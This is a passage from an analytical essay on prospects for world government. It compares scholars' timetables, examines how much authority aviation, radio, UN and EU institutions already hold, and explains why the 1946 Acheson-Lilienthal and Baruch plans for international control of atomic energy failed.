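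Wendt starts from Deudney's point that more destructive weapons push political units to merge. He adds that rivalry drives states to develop such weapons, but he doesn't think this alone would produce a world state. Nuclear deterrence makes the danger tolerable, because an aggressor can't expect to survive, and no state can trust the others to obey a common authority before it exists.

His solution to that problem requires people's identities to change, and he takes the mechanism from the German philosopher Hegel. People want others to recognise them as independent persons with rights, and groups want this too. A master can force a slave to acknowledge him, but acknowledgement from someone he considers worthless doesn't satisfy him, and keeping the slave down takes effort. Recognition is therefore stable only when it is equal.

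Two groups that recognise each other as equals also accept limits on what they may do to each other and begin to belong to a larger community. Wendt's example is the European states that recognised one another's sovereignty in 1648 and so became members of a society with common rules.

He expects five stages: a system of states, a society of states, a world society, collective security and finally a world state. States that recognise one another fight more limited wars, and later come to live in peace. A rogue state can still attack the others, so they agree to defend one another. But any of them can leave that arrangement, and a great power that leaves can do enormous damage. Only a world state can prevent states from leaving, so he thinks none of the earlier stages will last.

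Not all other scholars of international relations accepted this. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, argues that very little besides death is beyond human choice. Wendt accepts that people's choices affect the route and the speed, and that progress may stop for long periods, but not that choices can change the destination. This makes his theory very hard to test, because it has no deadline and so a century in which nothing happens doesn't count against it.

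The desire for recognition can also break states up. Wendt notes that a group may secede if a state refuses to recognise what makes it distinctive. The United Nations had 51 founding members and now has 193, largely because colonised peoples demanded recognition and got it by gaining their own states. Wendt can reply that these peoples had to become equals before they could unite, but then his theory fits both union and separation. Even if he is right, a government can learn very little from the theory about what it could achieve by 2050.

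### Several theories, one forecast

Jebari and Adler (2025) try not to rely on a single theory. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper for Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, they argue that realists, liberals and constructivists such as Wendt (who stress ideas and identities) all offer reasons to expect some kind of unified global order.

They define a world system of governance as one that would greatly reduce the risk of war between states, settle disputes using authority that people accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. Either a voluntary union of sovereign states or a centralised world state could qualify.

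Their realist argument comes from Deudney, who argues for common restraints on nuclear weapons. He would require several separate authorities to agree before anyone could use the weapons, but would not merge the world into one state. Their constructivist argument comes from Wendt.

The liberal argument starts with trade, which makes war more expensive and creates a demand for bodies to settle disputes. International institutions are hard to set up but easy to maintain, so states tend to keep them and gradually become tied into more of them. Democracies rarely fight one another, so if democracy spreads, states can disarm and trade more, which strengthens the institutions further. The result would be a union so interconnected that war within it would be virtually impossible.

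Jebari and Adler acknowledge that only Wendt provides a date. They base their own estimate of a few centuries on the quick growth of international norms and institutions over the past 50 years and on the rise in world trade from about 25 percent of global output in 1972 to about 63 percent in 2022.

This is weak evidence for a date. Two end points can't show whether trade is still growing faster than output, and there is no known level of trade at which countries unite. The theories also agree only because the definition is broad enough to include the different outcomes that Deudney, Wendt and the liberals each expect. Deudney opposes the kind of state that Wendt considers inevitable.

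Not all realists agree, either. Mearsheimer thinks that institutions mostly serve already powerful states, and that oceans prevent any one state from dominating the world. Jebari and Adler answer the point about oceans by noting that nuclear-powered fleets, space systems and cyberattacks have extended military reach. They leave the point about institutions to liberal scholars, although it is the more serious objection to a peaceful route.

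### Extending the historical trend

Another way to estimate a date is to measure how far political unification has gone over time and extend the trend. Taagepera did this in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997), using 5,000 years of data on the areas and populations of polities (separate political entities such as tribes, kingdoms and states).

Taagepera used the "effective number" of polities, which gives large polities more weight than small ones. The usual formula is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. If one polity holds half the world's land and five others hold a tenth each, the six have an effective number of 1 / (0.25 + 5 × 0.01), or about 3.3. He found that the effective number had fallen from nearly a million to 24 by area, and from about a thousand to 15 by population.

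He fitted exponential curves, which assume that the number halves at regular intervals, and they reach a single world polity around the year 4000. That date is uncertain because it depends heavily on whether one measures by area or by population. A rough calculation from his end points shows that the number has halved about every 330 years by area, which would leave one polity around the year 3500, but only about every 825 years by population, which puts the date near 5200.

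The starting point matters too. Taagepera found that polities suddenly grew larger around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600, so a curve that begins just before one of these jumps will be steeper than one that begins just after it.

The projected date also depends on the type of curve. In an earlier paper, *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978), he tracked the three largest states of each period and found that their area approached the world's total dry land along a roughly logistic curve. A logistic curve is S-shaped and flattens near its ceiling, so the date depends on how close to the ceiling a state must get to count as a world state. Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, projected future political integration from 289 archaeological traditions. Chase-Dunn, Anderson and Turchin (2005) wrote in a research proposal that the long-term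 trend would "probably eventually" produce a world state, but they gave no date.

For a world state to arrive by 2150, the effective number by area would have to halve about every 33 years, ten times as fast as its long-run average. If Bess and Wendt argue that nuclear weapons and modern communications make the old average irrelevant, which may be true, they can't also use the long history of growing states as evidence for their dates.

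Even if a world state arrived, history gives little reason to expect it to last, though Wendt and some liberals expect the final arrangement to be permanent. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* finds that large polities spent a median of 130 years above half their peak size, and that this figure did not change over five millennia. Past empires are an imperfect guide, because a world state would have no foreign rivals to bring it down.

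The projections also don't measure any stage between a world of sovereign states and a world state. If every country accepted inspection of its laboratories and computer chips, the effective number of polities would be the same as if there were no treaties at all. The projections are therefore not evidence about whether governments can reach levels two, three or four in the next few decades.

### Possible, but with no date

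In *The Universal Republic*, Koenig-Archibugi (2024) declines to estimate how likely a world state is, partly because social scientists have a poor record of forecasting social change. He asks instead whether a democratic, federal world state is feasible enough to be worth considering. It would have to be both viable (reasonably likely to last and work as intended) and achievable (reachable by some path from the present).

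To test whether a world republic could be viable, he studied how long democracy has survived in most of the world's countries over 120 years. He used a machine-learning method called the lasso, which keeps only the variables that help a prediction. He then gave the model the geography, economy and culture of the whole world, as if it were one country, and estimated how long democracy would last there. He concludes that a world republic could be viable.

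Estimating this from data is better than arguing from Kant, as many philosophers have done. But no country in the data had eight billion people or existed without other states, so the model can't show whether having no foreign enemies would make a democracy safer or remove one of the things holding it together.

To assess achievability, Koenig-Archibugi draws on opinion surveys, among other evidence, and considers citizens separately from governments. The wording of such surveys matters a great deal. Bess thinks most people who hear "world government" imagine either a tyrannical superstate or a feeble United Nations. A question that uses only that phrase will partly measure how people feel about these images. Describing an elected body with limited powers would instead measure support for that specific proposal. Even strong public support wouldn't be enough, because governments would have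 to hand over the power.

### The timetables compared

Placing the proposals on the ladder of control makes their dates easier to compare. The placements are approximate because some proposals don't fit a single level.

| Who | What they propose or expect | Level | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes | Licensing and tracking of synthetic biology equipment, with international enforcement | 3 to 4 | No date |
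| Bess, first stage | New treaties, some with inspections, and moderate UN reform | 2 to 3 | By about 2032 to 2042 |
| Lopez-Claros and colleagues | A new or revised UN Charter with binding powers | 4, in part | Conference in 2025, no date for the result |
| Bess, second stage | A much stronger United Nations | 4, in part | Around 2100 |
| Bess, third stage | A global federal government | 5 | Around 2150 |
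| Wendt | A world state | 5 | Roughly 2100 to 2200, as a guess |
| Jebari and Adler | A world system of governance, from a close union to a world state | 3 to 5 | Within a few centuries |
| Taagepera | A single world polity | 5 | Around 4000 |
| Koenig-Archibugi | A democratic federal world state | 5 | No date |

Nobody in the table puts level five before 2100, so sceptics who say there will be no world government in the next few decades agree with its best-known defenders. The two sides disagree much more about Bess's first stage, especially his treaty on AI and cyberwarfare, which he hoped to see by the early 2040s. Kyle Chan has doubts about a similar agreement, an AI arms control treaty, though he was talking about the foreseeable future and Bess about two decades.

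The long dates also weaken world government as an answer to dangerous technology. Jebari and Adler cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of human extinction or irreversible social collapse this century. If the risk stayed at that rate, the chance of such a catastrophe would be about 20 percent before 2150, 28 percent before the end of Wendt's range and 97 percent before the year 4000. Ord's figure is one person's judgement, and the constant rate is an assumption. But on any of these timetables, people would have to manage the risk for the next hundred years or so with treaties, inspectors and whatever else separate governments can agree on.

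## How much international authority already exists?

Governments have already agreed on a good deal. Bess devotes a chapter of *Planet in Peril* to the growth of international institutions since 1900 and calls it a promising track record. Other reformers are gloomier. In *The Challenges of the 21st Century*, Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) call the present institutions "largely inadequate" and point out that no body has legal authority over the global environment. Both views can be right, because governments have given up far more control in some fields than in others. Civil aviation is among those where they have given up the most.

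### How an aviation rule gets made

In late 1944, during the Second World War, 52 governments met in Chicago to write a treaty on civil aviation. The treaty created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that now has 193 member states. ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices on subjects such as pilot licences, flight recorders, collision warnings and the carriage of lithium batteries. A new one typically takes about two years to adopt.

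Heffernan and Schwartz (2024), in Microsoft's *Global Governance: Goals and Lessons for AI*, describe how ICAO makes a safety rule. ICAO's Council of 36 elected states refers a safety problem to a commission of 19 members. One of the commission's technical panels researches the problem and drafts a rule. Governments may recommend the panels' experts, but the experts don't represent them. The commission settles the text and sends it to the Council, where two-thirds of the members must approve it. All member states then have three months to object. Unless a majority object, the rule takes effect four months after the Council adopted it.

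Twenty-four states can set an aviation standard for 193, and it takes 97 objections to stop them. Unlike an ordinary treaty, the standard binds a government that does nothing. Shipping has a similar procedure. *From Scoring to Aggregation* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) explains that the International Maritime Organization began to treat silence as consent in 1972 because, as its membership grew, it was getting harder to collect ratifications from two-thirds of members.

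A state can still opt out of an aviation standard, but Article 38 of the Chicago Convention requires it to tell ICAO immediately how its own rules differ. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)* says that this duty covers only standards, though ICAO urges states to report differences from recommended practices too. Some states don't opt out but comply late. One paper submitted to the ICAO Assembly proposed investigating why countries around the world were struggling to meet the start dates of certain standards.

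However, a government that opts out risks leaving its airlines unable to land abroad. The convention obliges other states to accept its pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if these meet the minimum standards.

### What a failed audit costs

ICAO sends auditors to check whether each state's laws and regulations meet its standards, and it publishes the results, including any significant safety concerns. It leaves inspections of airlines and airports to national regulators, and it can't punish a state that fails an audit.

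Other states punish countries that fall short of International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) audits foreign regulators itself and puts each country in Category 1 if it meets the standards or Category 2 if it doesn't. The European Union asks countries to audit themselves, but also bars blacklisted airlines from its airports.

The FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021. As a result, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own flight codes. The FAA also sent technical help, and it restored Mexico to Category 1 in September 2023.

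This arrangement combines common rules with private enforcement, and it works because the enforcers own something everyone wants. Heffernan and Schwartz note that the FAA's ratings matter so much because the United States is the world's largest market for air travel. Few airlines would care if a small country's regulator issued ratings.

The large markets are not completely immune either. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and European regulators did so the day after that. The United States, where Boeing builds it, followed a day later. Each government acted separately, and ICAO has no power to ground an aircraft.

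ICAO's authority is also much weaker outside safety. Airlines get most of their international routes through deals between pairs of governments. The United States sets its own security rules for incoming flights and can turn away an airline that doesn't follow them, whatever the convention provides about access to airports. The European Union grew impatient with ICAO over carbon emissions and tried to bring foreign airlines into its own trading scheme. ICAO's compromise was an offsetting scheme that is voluntary until the end of 2026, and China and Russia declined to commit to the voluntary phase. Every country benefits from preventing mid-air collisions, but cutting emissions costs some countries more than others.

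The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization can rule on disputes between member states, but governments rarely ask it to and usually settle before it decides. In May 2025 it ruled on the merits of a dispute for the first time, finding that Russia had breached the Chicago Convention in the shooting down of Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. Russia rejected the finding, and the Council could not make it pay compensation.

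Aviation is a limited model for governing dangerous technologies, for two reasons. The Chicago Convention applies only to civil aircraft, so air forces are exempt. And ICAO's auditors mostly look for incompetence, such as a shortage of trained inspectors, which a government has little reason to hide and may get help with if it admits it. An audit designed to find such problems would probably miss a secret weapons programme, which a government has strong reasons to hide.

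### Sharing out the radio spectrum

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) began in 1865 as a telegraph union and now has 194 member states. Every three or four years they meet to revise the Radio Regulations, a binding treaty that divides radio frequencies among uses such as broadcasting, mobile phones, air navigation and satellites. National governments then license the transmitters.

Satellites need more coordination. A government files the planned frequencies and orbit with the ITU, negotiates with any state whose systems the new satellite might interfere with, and enters the result in a master register. The entry gives the satellite a right to protection from interference by systems registered later.

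States mostly comply with the ITU's radio rules because ignoring them would hurt their own interests too. Unlike a cheat in the arms race game, a country that broadcasts on its neighbour's frequency spoils its own signal as well. Agreements of this kind need little enforcement, and the ITU has almost no power to enforce its rules. In 2024 its Radio Regulations Board asked Russia to stop transmissions from its territory that were disrupting European satellites, but the board could not penalise Russia for refusing.

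The ITU's constitution also contains a military exemption, which leaves member states "entire freedom" over military radio installations, though they should avoid harmful interference as far as possible. The ITU is therefore a weak precedent for governing a technology that armies want, except in its civilian uses.

### A law for every state, and the veto

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004, requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. States must ban these groups from acquiring such weapons, guard and account for the relevant materials, and control their borders and exports. The Council adopted the resolution a few months after the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology to several countries.

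Few governments had to agree. The Security Council has 15 members, and a resolution needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Those 15 governments made law for the whole world, including states that had refused to join the treaties on the same weapons. States did not have to ratify it and cannot opt out. This is legally stronger than anything ICAO can do.

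Resolution 1540 is weaker in practice. A Security Council committee collects governments' reports on what they have done to carry it out, and can offer or arrange help. The committee can't inspect a laboratory or punish a government that has passed no laws. The resolution is therefore only at level two of the ladder of control, although the Security Council has more legal power than any other body in the world.

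The veto restricts what the Council can do with that power. The permanent members could all support Resolution 1540 because it restrained terrorists and left their own arsenals alone. When their interests diverge, the Council usually can't act. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts that had monitored sanctions on North Korea for about 15 years, and the panel closed the following month. The Council can make law quickly for other states, but any permanent member could block a resolution to restrain its own work on a dangerous technology.

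### The European Union

The 27 members of the European Union have pooled more sovereignty than any other group of states. On most subjects, their governments can approve a law if 55 percent of them, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, support it. The elected European Parliament must usually agree too. Once passed, the law binds even the governments that voted against it.

The Court of Justice can fine a member that disobeys. In June 2024 it ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for failing to follow an earlier ruling on asylum. Hungary didn't pay, so the European Commission, the Union's executive, began deducting the money from funds it owed Hungary. The Union can do this without an army because it controls a budget that Hungary wants a share of, much as the FAA controls access to a market that Mexico wants to serve.

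The Union's early history is more relevant to dangerous technologies than its present size. It grew out of a community that France, West Germany and four other countries set up in 1952 to run their coal and steel industries, partly because coal and steel were needed for war. France and Germany had been fighting each other seven years earlier. The community's independent High Authority set the budget and made the final decision on some policies. Hooghe and colleagues identify this as one of only two cases in their data where an organisation's secretariat has made final decisions. A second community followed for nuclear energy. Its treaty makes enriched uranium and plutonium the property of the community, but exempts material meant for defence from its safeguards.

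Several things that made this possible don't exist worldwide. The six were neighbouring democracies under American protection against the same enemy, and all of them expected to get richer from a common market. They could also refuse to admit countries that were unlike them, whereas a global body has to include countries of every kind.

The voting rule would also cause trouble. India and China together have about 35 percent of the world's people, so a 65 percent population threshold would bring them close to having a joint veto. The United States, with about 4 percent, could lose any vote. It is hard to imagine the US government accepting that for a technology it thought its security depended on. Even the European Union's members still require unanimity on foreign policy and defence.

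Other regions have copied parts of the design with mixed results. GIGA's *The Rising Authority of International Organisations* (2017), a paper from a German research institute, counts ten working copies of the Court of Justice, most of them in Africa. Southern African governments set one up in 2006, under pressure from the European Union. The court was strong on paper, but when it ruled against Zimbabwe in a human rights case, Robert Mugabe's government refused to comply and built a coalition of states that first sidelined the court and then abolished it.

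### Measuring the trend

These examples might be unusual, so data on a larger group is useful. Hooghe and colleagues' Measure of International Authority scores 76 international organisations for every year since 1950 or their founding. It measures two kinds of authority, delegation and pooling. Delegation is the power that states give to people who don't represent governments, such as secretariats, parliaments and judges. Pooling is the power that governments exercise jointly, so that one of them can be outvoted. Both scores run from 0, where states keep full control, to 1.

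The researchers examine six kinds of decision: admitting members, suspending them, changing the constitution, setting the budget, dealing with members that don't pay, and making policy. For pooling, a simple majority vote scores 1, a supermajority 0.66, consensus 0.33, and each state deciding for itself 0. They then reduce the score if the decision isn't fully binding or needs domestic ratification.

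These reductions can matter more than the voting rule. Suppose a body decides policy by simple majority, which scores 1, but its decisions are non-binding. Multiplying by the 0.25 weight for non-binding decisions gives it a score of 0.25. A body that decides by consensus, and whose decisions bind everyone without ratification, scores higher, at 0.33, even though each member has a veto.

For the 51 organisations that existed throughout the period from 1975 to 2010, the averages rose as follows.

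| | 1975 | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Pooling | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Delegation grew by half and pooling by about a fifth, mostly after the Cold War. The increase in delegation is equivalent to replacing occasional arbitration between states with a permanent court that hears cases from private parties and can authorise retaliation. The increase in pooling is equivalent to moving two of the six kinds of decision from consensus to a vote by a large majority. These are real changes, but both averages were still closer to full state control than to the opposite end of the scale. At the pace of 1992 to 2010, average pooling would not reach 0.5 until the 2060s.

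Governments do sometimes go much further. ICAO and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have abolished the national veto for all six kinds of decision. In the whole dataset, individual states have the final say on only about 1 percent of more than 21,000 coded decisions. (Consensus counts as a collective decision here, so a state can often still block what it dislikes.)

GIGA argues that giving up the veto is the most serious loss of sovereignty, because other states can then overrule a government. Governments accept this, in its account, when the organisation would otherwise be deadlocked and when its work touches only a small, non-central part of their power. That fits ICAO and the shipping organisation, which have one technical job each. Organisations with a broad remit, such as regional unions, seldom drop the veto and instead hand more work to secretariats and courts.

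This makes ICAO's voting rules hard to extend to a weapon or a strategic technology. A body with one narrow task would meet only half of the condition, because states would not regard the technology as peripheral. The more powerful they believed it to be, the less willing they would be to risk losing a vote on it.

The scores also record what the rules permit, so a power counts fully even if nobody has used it. They do not reflect the importance of the subject either. For example, the organisation whose pooling score rose most, from 0.04 in 1950 to 0.54 in 2010, governs international carriage by rail. *The International Authority Database*, which describes a different dataset, finds that the power to monitor and enforce is weaker than the power to set agendas and settle disputes. Control of a dangerous technology would depend most on monitoring and enforcement.

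### How often organisations die

Most intergovernmental organisations have survived, which makes the growth in their powers more significant. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them, or 39 percent, had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half were gone within 20.

Some international organizations that no longer exist were powerful. A commission that European states set up in 1856 to manage the lower Danube had its own ships, police and courts. It survived the First World War, but shifts of power in eastern Europe led to its end in 1939. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later paper, *What Kills International Organizations?*, identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of such endings.

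The risk of closure varies a lot by type. Organisations with worldwide membership survive better than regional ones, and technical bodies survive better than most others. Security organisations close more often than average, tend to close during geopolitical upheavals, and usually have no successor. When a technical body closes, governments often replace it with a new one that does similar work. A body to control a dangerous technology would be both technical and concerned with security, so it's unclear from these figures how long it would last.

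Large organisations are sturdier. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 deaths among major bodies since 1815. An organisation can also fade without closing, but Debre and Dijkstra (2023), in *Are international organisations in decline?*, find that the number of organisations and their authority, membership, staff and output have grown or at worst stagnated since 1945. They also find that mentions of international organisations in national leaders' annual speeches at the UN General Assembly peaked in 1996 and have fallen since.

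Speeches are a rough guide, since leaders may talk least about the bodies that work best, such as the one that sets standards for flight recorders. But the finding suggests that governments can keep an institution going while handling their most important business elsewhere.

### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

Most of this evidence predates the recent retreat. The published averages for authority end in 2010 (though Hooghe and colleagues have since extended the dataset to 2019), and the mortality figures end in 2015.

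On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations. The list included the UN's framework treaty on climate change and the scientific panel that assesses climate research. The American withdrawal from the World Health Organization, ordered a year earlier, took effect later that month. The United States had also given notice that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

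The list did not include ICAO, the ITU or the International Atomic Energy Agency. UNESCO and ICAO have similar voting rules, and neither gives any country a veto, so the lack of a veto can't by itself explain why the administration left UNESCO and stayed in ICAO. American airlines and manufacturers need common aviation rules every day, and leaving ICAO would immediately cost them money.

Past withdrawals were often temporary. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* examines exits between 1815 and 2014 and finds that organisations generally survive the departure of one member, though the risk of collapse rises with the share of members that leave. Organisations also tend to survive when the dominant power in a region leaves, and that power often returns after reforms. The United States has left UNESCO twice before and rejoined both times. But no earlier case closely resembles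 the largest contributor leaving dozens of bodies at once, so this record may understate the risk.

Money is a more immediate problem. Members owed the UN's regular budget a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, equal to nearly half of the roughly $3.45 billion the General Assembly had approved for 2026. The United States, which is supposed to pay 22 percent of the budget, owed most of that debt. In a letter to member states in January 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the cash could run out by July. He also complained about a rule that required the UN to credit unspent money to its members even when they had never paid it.

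Five European countries have also retreated, in their case because of Russia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. They were the first countries to leave it. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. A country at peace can leave with only six months' notice.

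About 160 states remain in the landmine treaty, but others have left. A country that leaves regains a weapon and loses almost nothing except its reputation, whereas a country that abandoned ICAO's aviation standards would put its airlines' access to foreign airports at risk. This difference matters for any treaty on a powerful technology, because members will be tempted to leave once a threatening neighbour acquires what they have given up. They would be more likely to stay if membership also gave them benefits they could not get outside, such as access to materials, equipment or markets.

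### Where the claim holds

The claim that international authority is further along than people recognise is right about law-making and much less right about control.

| Field | Who makes the rules | Can a state refuse? | Who enforces them | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Two-thirds of a 36-state council | Yes, by declaring a difference | Other states, through access to their markets | Military aircraft |
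| Radio spectrum | Conferences of all members | Yes, by reservation | Mostly self-interest | Military radio |
| Resolution 1540 | Nine of 15 Council members, with no veto | No | Each state at home | The arsenals of states |
| European Union | A weighted majority, usually with an elected parliament | Rarely, except by leaving | Courts, fines and withheld funds | Defence |

The claim is clearly correct at level two, binding rules. Governments routinely accept rules that they did not individually approve, and they do so in more fields than people usually associate with "global governance". Examples include rules on aviation and shipping, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540.

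Civil aviation has a mild form of level three, inspected rules, in which inspectors mainly look for weak regulators. It shows that nearly every government will let foreigners examine some of its official work and publish the faults. Whether rivals would let them search for a hidden weapon is a separate question, and the relevant evidence comes from the nuclear and chemical inspectorates.

Level four, where a common body licenses or runs the technology, is rare. The European Coal and Steel Community did this for six countries. The International Seabed Authority does it now for mining the ocean floor beyond national waters, where companies need its permission even to explore. But the United States never joined, and in 2025 Trump ordered his officials to speed up American licences for the same seabed. An international licence is worth much less if a powerful state that doesn't recognise the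 licensing body will issue its own.

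## Why did the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy fail?

The United States made the most ambitious attempt at level four in June 1946, ten months after it dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. It formally proposed that an international authority should own the world's most dangerous atomic plants. The Soviet Union replied with a rival plan, and by the end of the year the talks had failed.

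Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call the failure "overdetermined" in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a working paper from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. They think the plan faced so many obstacles that removing one or two would not have saved it.

### Why inspectors were not enough

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to pursue international control of atomic energy in 1944, before the bomb had been built. Churchill thought Bohr should perhaps be locked up as a security risk. After Hiroshima, the idea quickly became respectable. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the US State Department needed a plan to present to it. A committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-in-command, asked five consultants to write one. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, chaired the group,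 and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its leading scientist.

The consultants, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), took about seven weeks to produce *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Like most people, they started with the idea of a treaty banning atomic weapons, with inspectors to check compliance, but they unanimously abandoned it.

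Their main reason was that making fuel for power stations and explosive for bombs involves many of the same steps, so an inspector in a national plant would have to work out what the government intended to do with the product. The consultants cited an estimate that a single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as meters. The inspectors would also have to know as much as the engineers they were watching, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Few first-rate scientists would want a career in policing, and their constant questions about a country's honesty would cause resentment.

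So the consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could still operate research reactors and eventually power stations, using fuel leased from the Authority.

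Ownership would make the remaining inspections much easier. If the Authority alone may mine uranium, anyone else's uranium mine breaks the rules, whatever its purpose. The consultants wrote that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". The Authority would also do its own research, so it could hire good people and would probably recognise a new way of making a bomb.

A government could still seize the plants on its own territory, and the consultants accepted that a few United Nations guards could not stop it. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among several countries. A seizure would be a clear sign of warlike intent, and the other countries would have plants of their own to take over. Everyone would then have some time to prepare, and nobody would start far ahead. This offered fairly modest security. The drawback was that countries that had never had such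 plants would get them, and would keep them if the Authority collapsed.

One part of the scheme depended on a technique that did not work as hoped. The Authority would "denature" the fuel it leased out by mixing in another isotope to make it useless for bombs. The consultants admitted that a skilled team could undo this, and guessed that material from one power reactor might yield a few weapons after two or three years. Other scientists soon criticised the idea, as did General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme. Without denaturing, the Authority would have had to own or closely guard ordinary power stations too.

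### What Baruch changed and Gromyko proposed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote parts of the plan. On 14 June 1946, he told the United Nations commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech.

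The consultants had relied more on openness and cooperation than on threats, according to an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which could include an atomic attack. He demanded that no Security Council veto protect a state that broke the atomic rules. He also wanted to return mining and refining to private industry, and to start with a survey of Soviet resources.

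Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates applauded the speech and then privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Five days after the speech, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a plan with the steps in the opposite order.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants | The Authority | The Authority, but private firms do the mining | National governments |
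| First step | Control of uranium and thorium worldwide | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| When the American bombs go | Late, with no date | Late | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who punishes violators | Other states, once warned | The United Nations, with no veto | Each state under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Left open | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

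In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Other governments understood this as a Soviet veto. A treaty could hardly control Soviet laboratories unless the Soviet Union joined it.

Baruch and Gromyko argued at length about the veto, but it probably mattered little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, and no UN vote would stop them. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made much the same criticism. But Baruch had told the American public that the clause removing the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to give it up.

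### Who goes first

The order of the steps was a more serious problem, because the two sides had different things to give up. The United States had bombs, working plants and long-range bombers. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had only "two cards", which were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium and thorium. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to disclose this information before the United States decided whether to continue.

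If Stalin had agreed and the Americans had walked out after the survey, they would have learned a lot about Soviet mines and perhaps where to drop their bombs, and the Soviet Union would have got nothing in return. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Gromyko's proposal put the risk on the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, well before anyone could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

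Negotiators often deal with this kind of mistrust by splitting a bargain into small steps, so that neither side can lose much at once. That is difficult when the bargain includes information, which can't be taken back. The Americans could have replaced a bomb they had destroyed, since they would still have had the engineers, but Soviet officials could not have made foreign surveyors forget where a mine was. Sharing American secrets was also irreversible, and Acheson's committee estimated that the facts needed just to discuss the plan might save a well-equipped rival up to a year out of five.

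The sequencing problem predated Baruch, though he made it worse. The Acheson-Lilienthal report also put the survey of raw materials first and set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. Barnard and colleagues thought governments could settle the timetable later because it affected whether states would accept the plan, not whether the plan would work. That was technically reasonable, but it left out the hardest part of the negotiation.

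The plan also had very little time to work. The consultants expected the transition to international control to take years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just over three years after Baruch's speech. If the transition had lasted longer than that, Stalin would have had to stop his bomb program when it was nearly finished, while the United States might still have had bombs.

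### Did either government want a deal?

Stalin probably did not want an agreement. He fully committed to building a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors in. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project, and that Stalin knew Truman would keep his bombs too. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

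The Soviet fear of inspectors was not just an excuse. Some American generals wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Truman's government never adopted this proposal, and it had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, but Soviet officials could reasonably worry that the Americans would use inspections to choose targets.

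Many American officials also thought they could manage without an agreement. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he was secretly trying to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. Others thought the war had left the Soviet Union too poor to build one, but its economy in 1946 was roughly 14 times the total cost of the Manhattan Project, according to a calculation Zaidi and Dafoe credit to the researcher Carl Shulman. The American army was also shrinking, and the bomb looked like the cheapest way to defend Western Europe.

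In terms of the race game, American leaders thought they had already won and would stay ahead for a long time, so they saw little reason to make large concessions. They were wrong about how long their lead would last. Better intelligence might have made Truman keener on a treaty, but it might equally have strengthened the case for attacking first.

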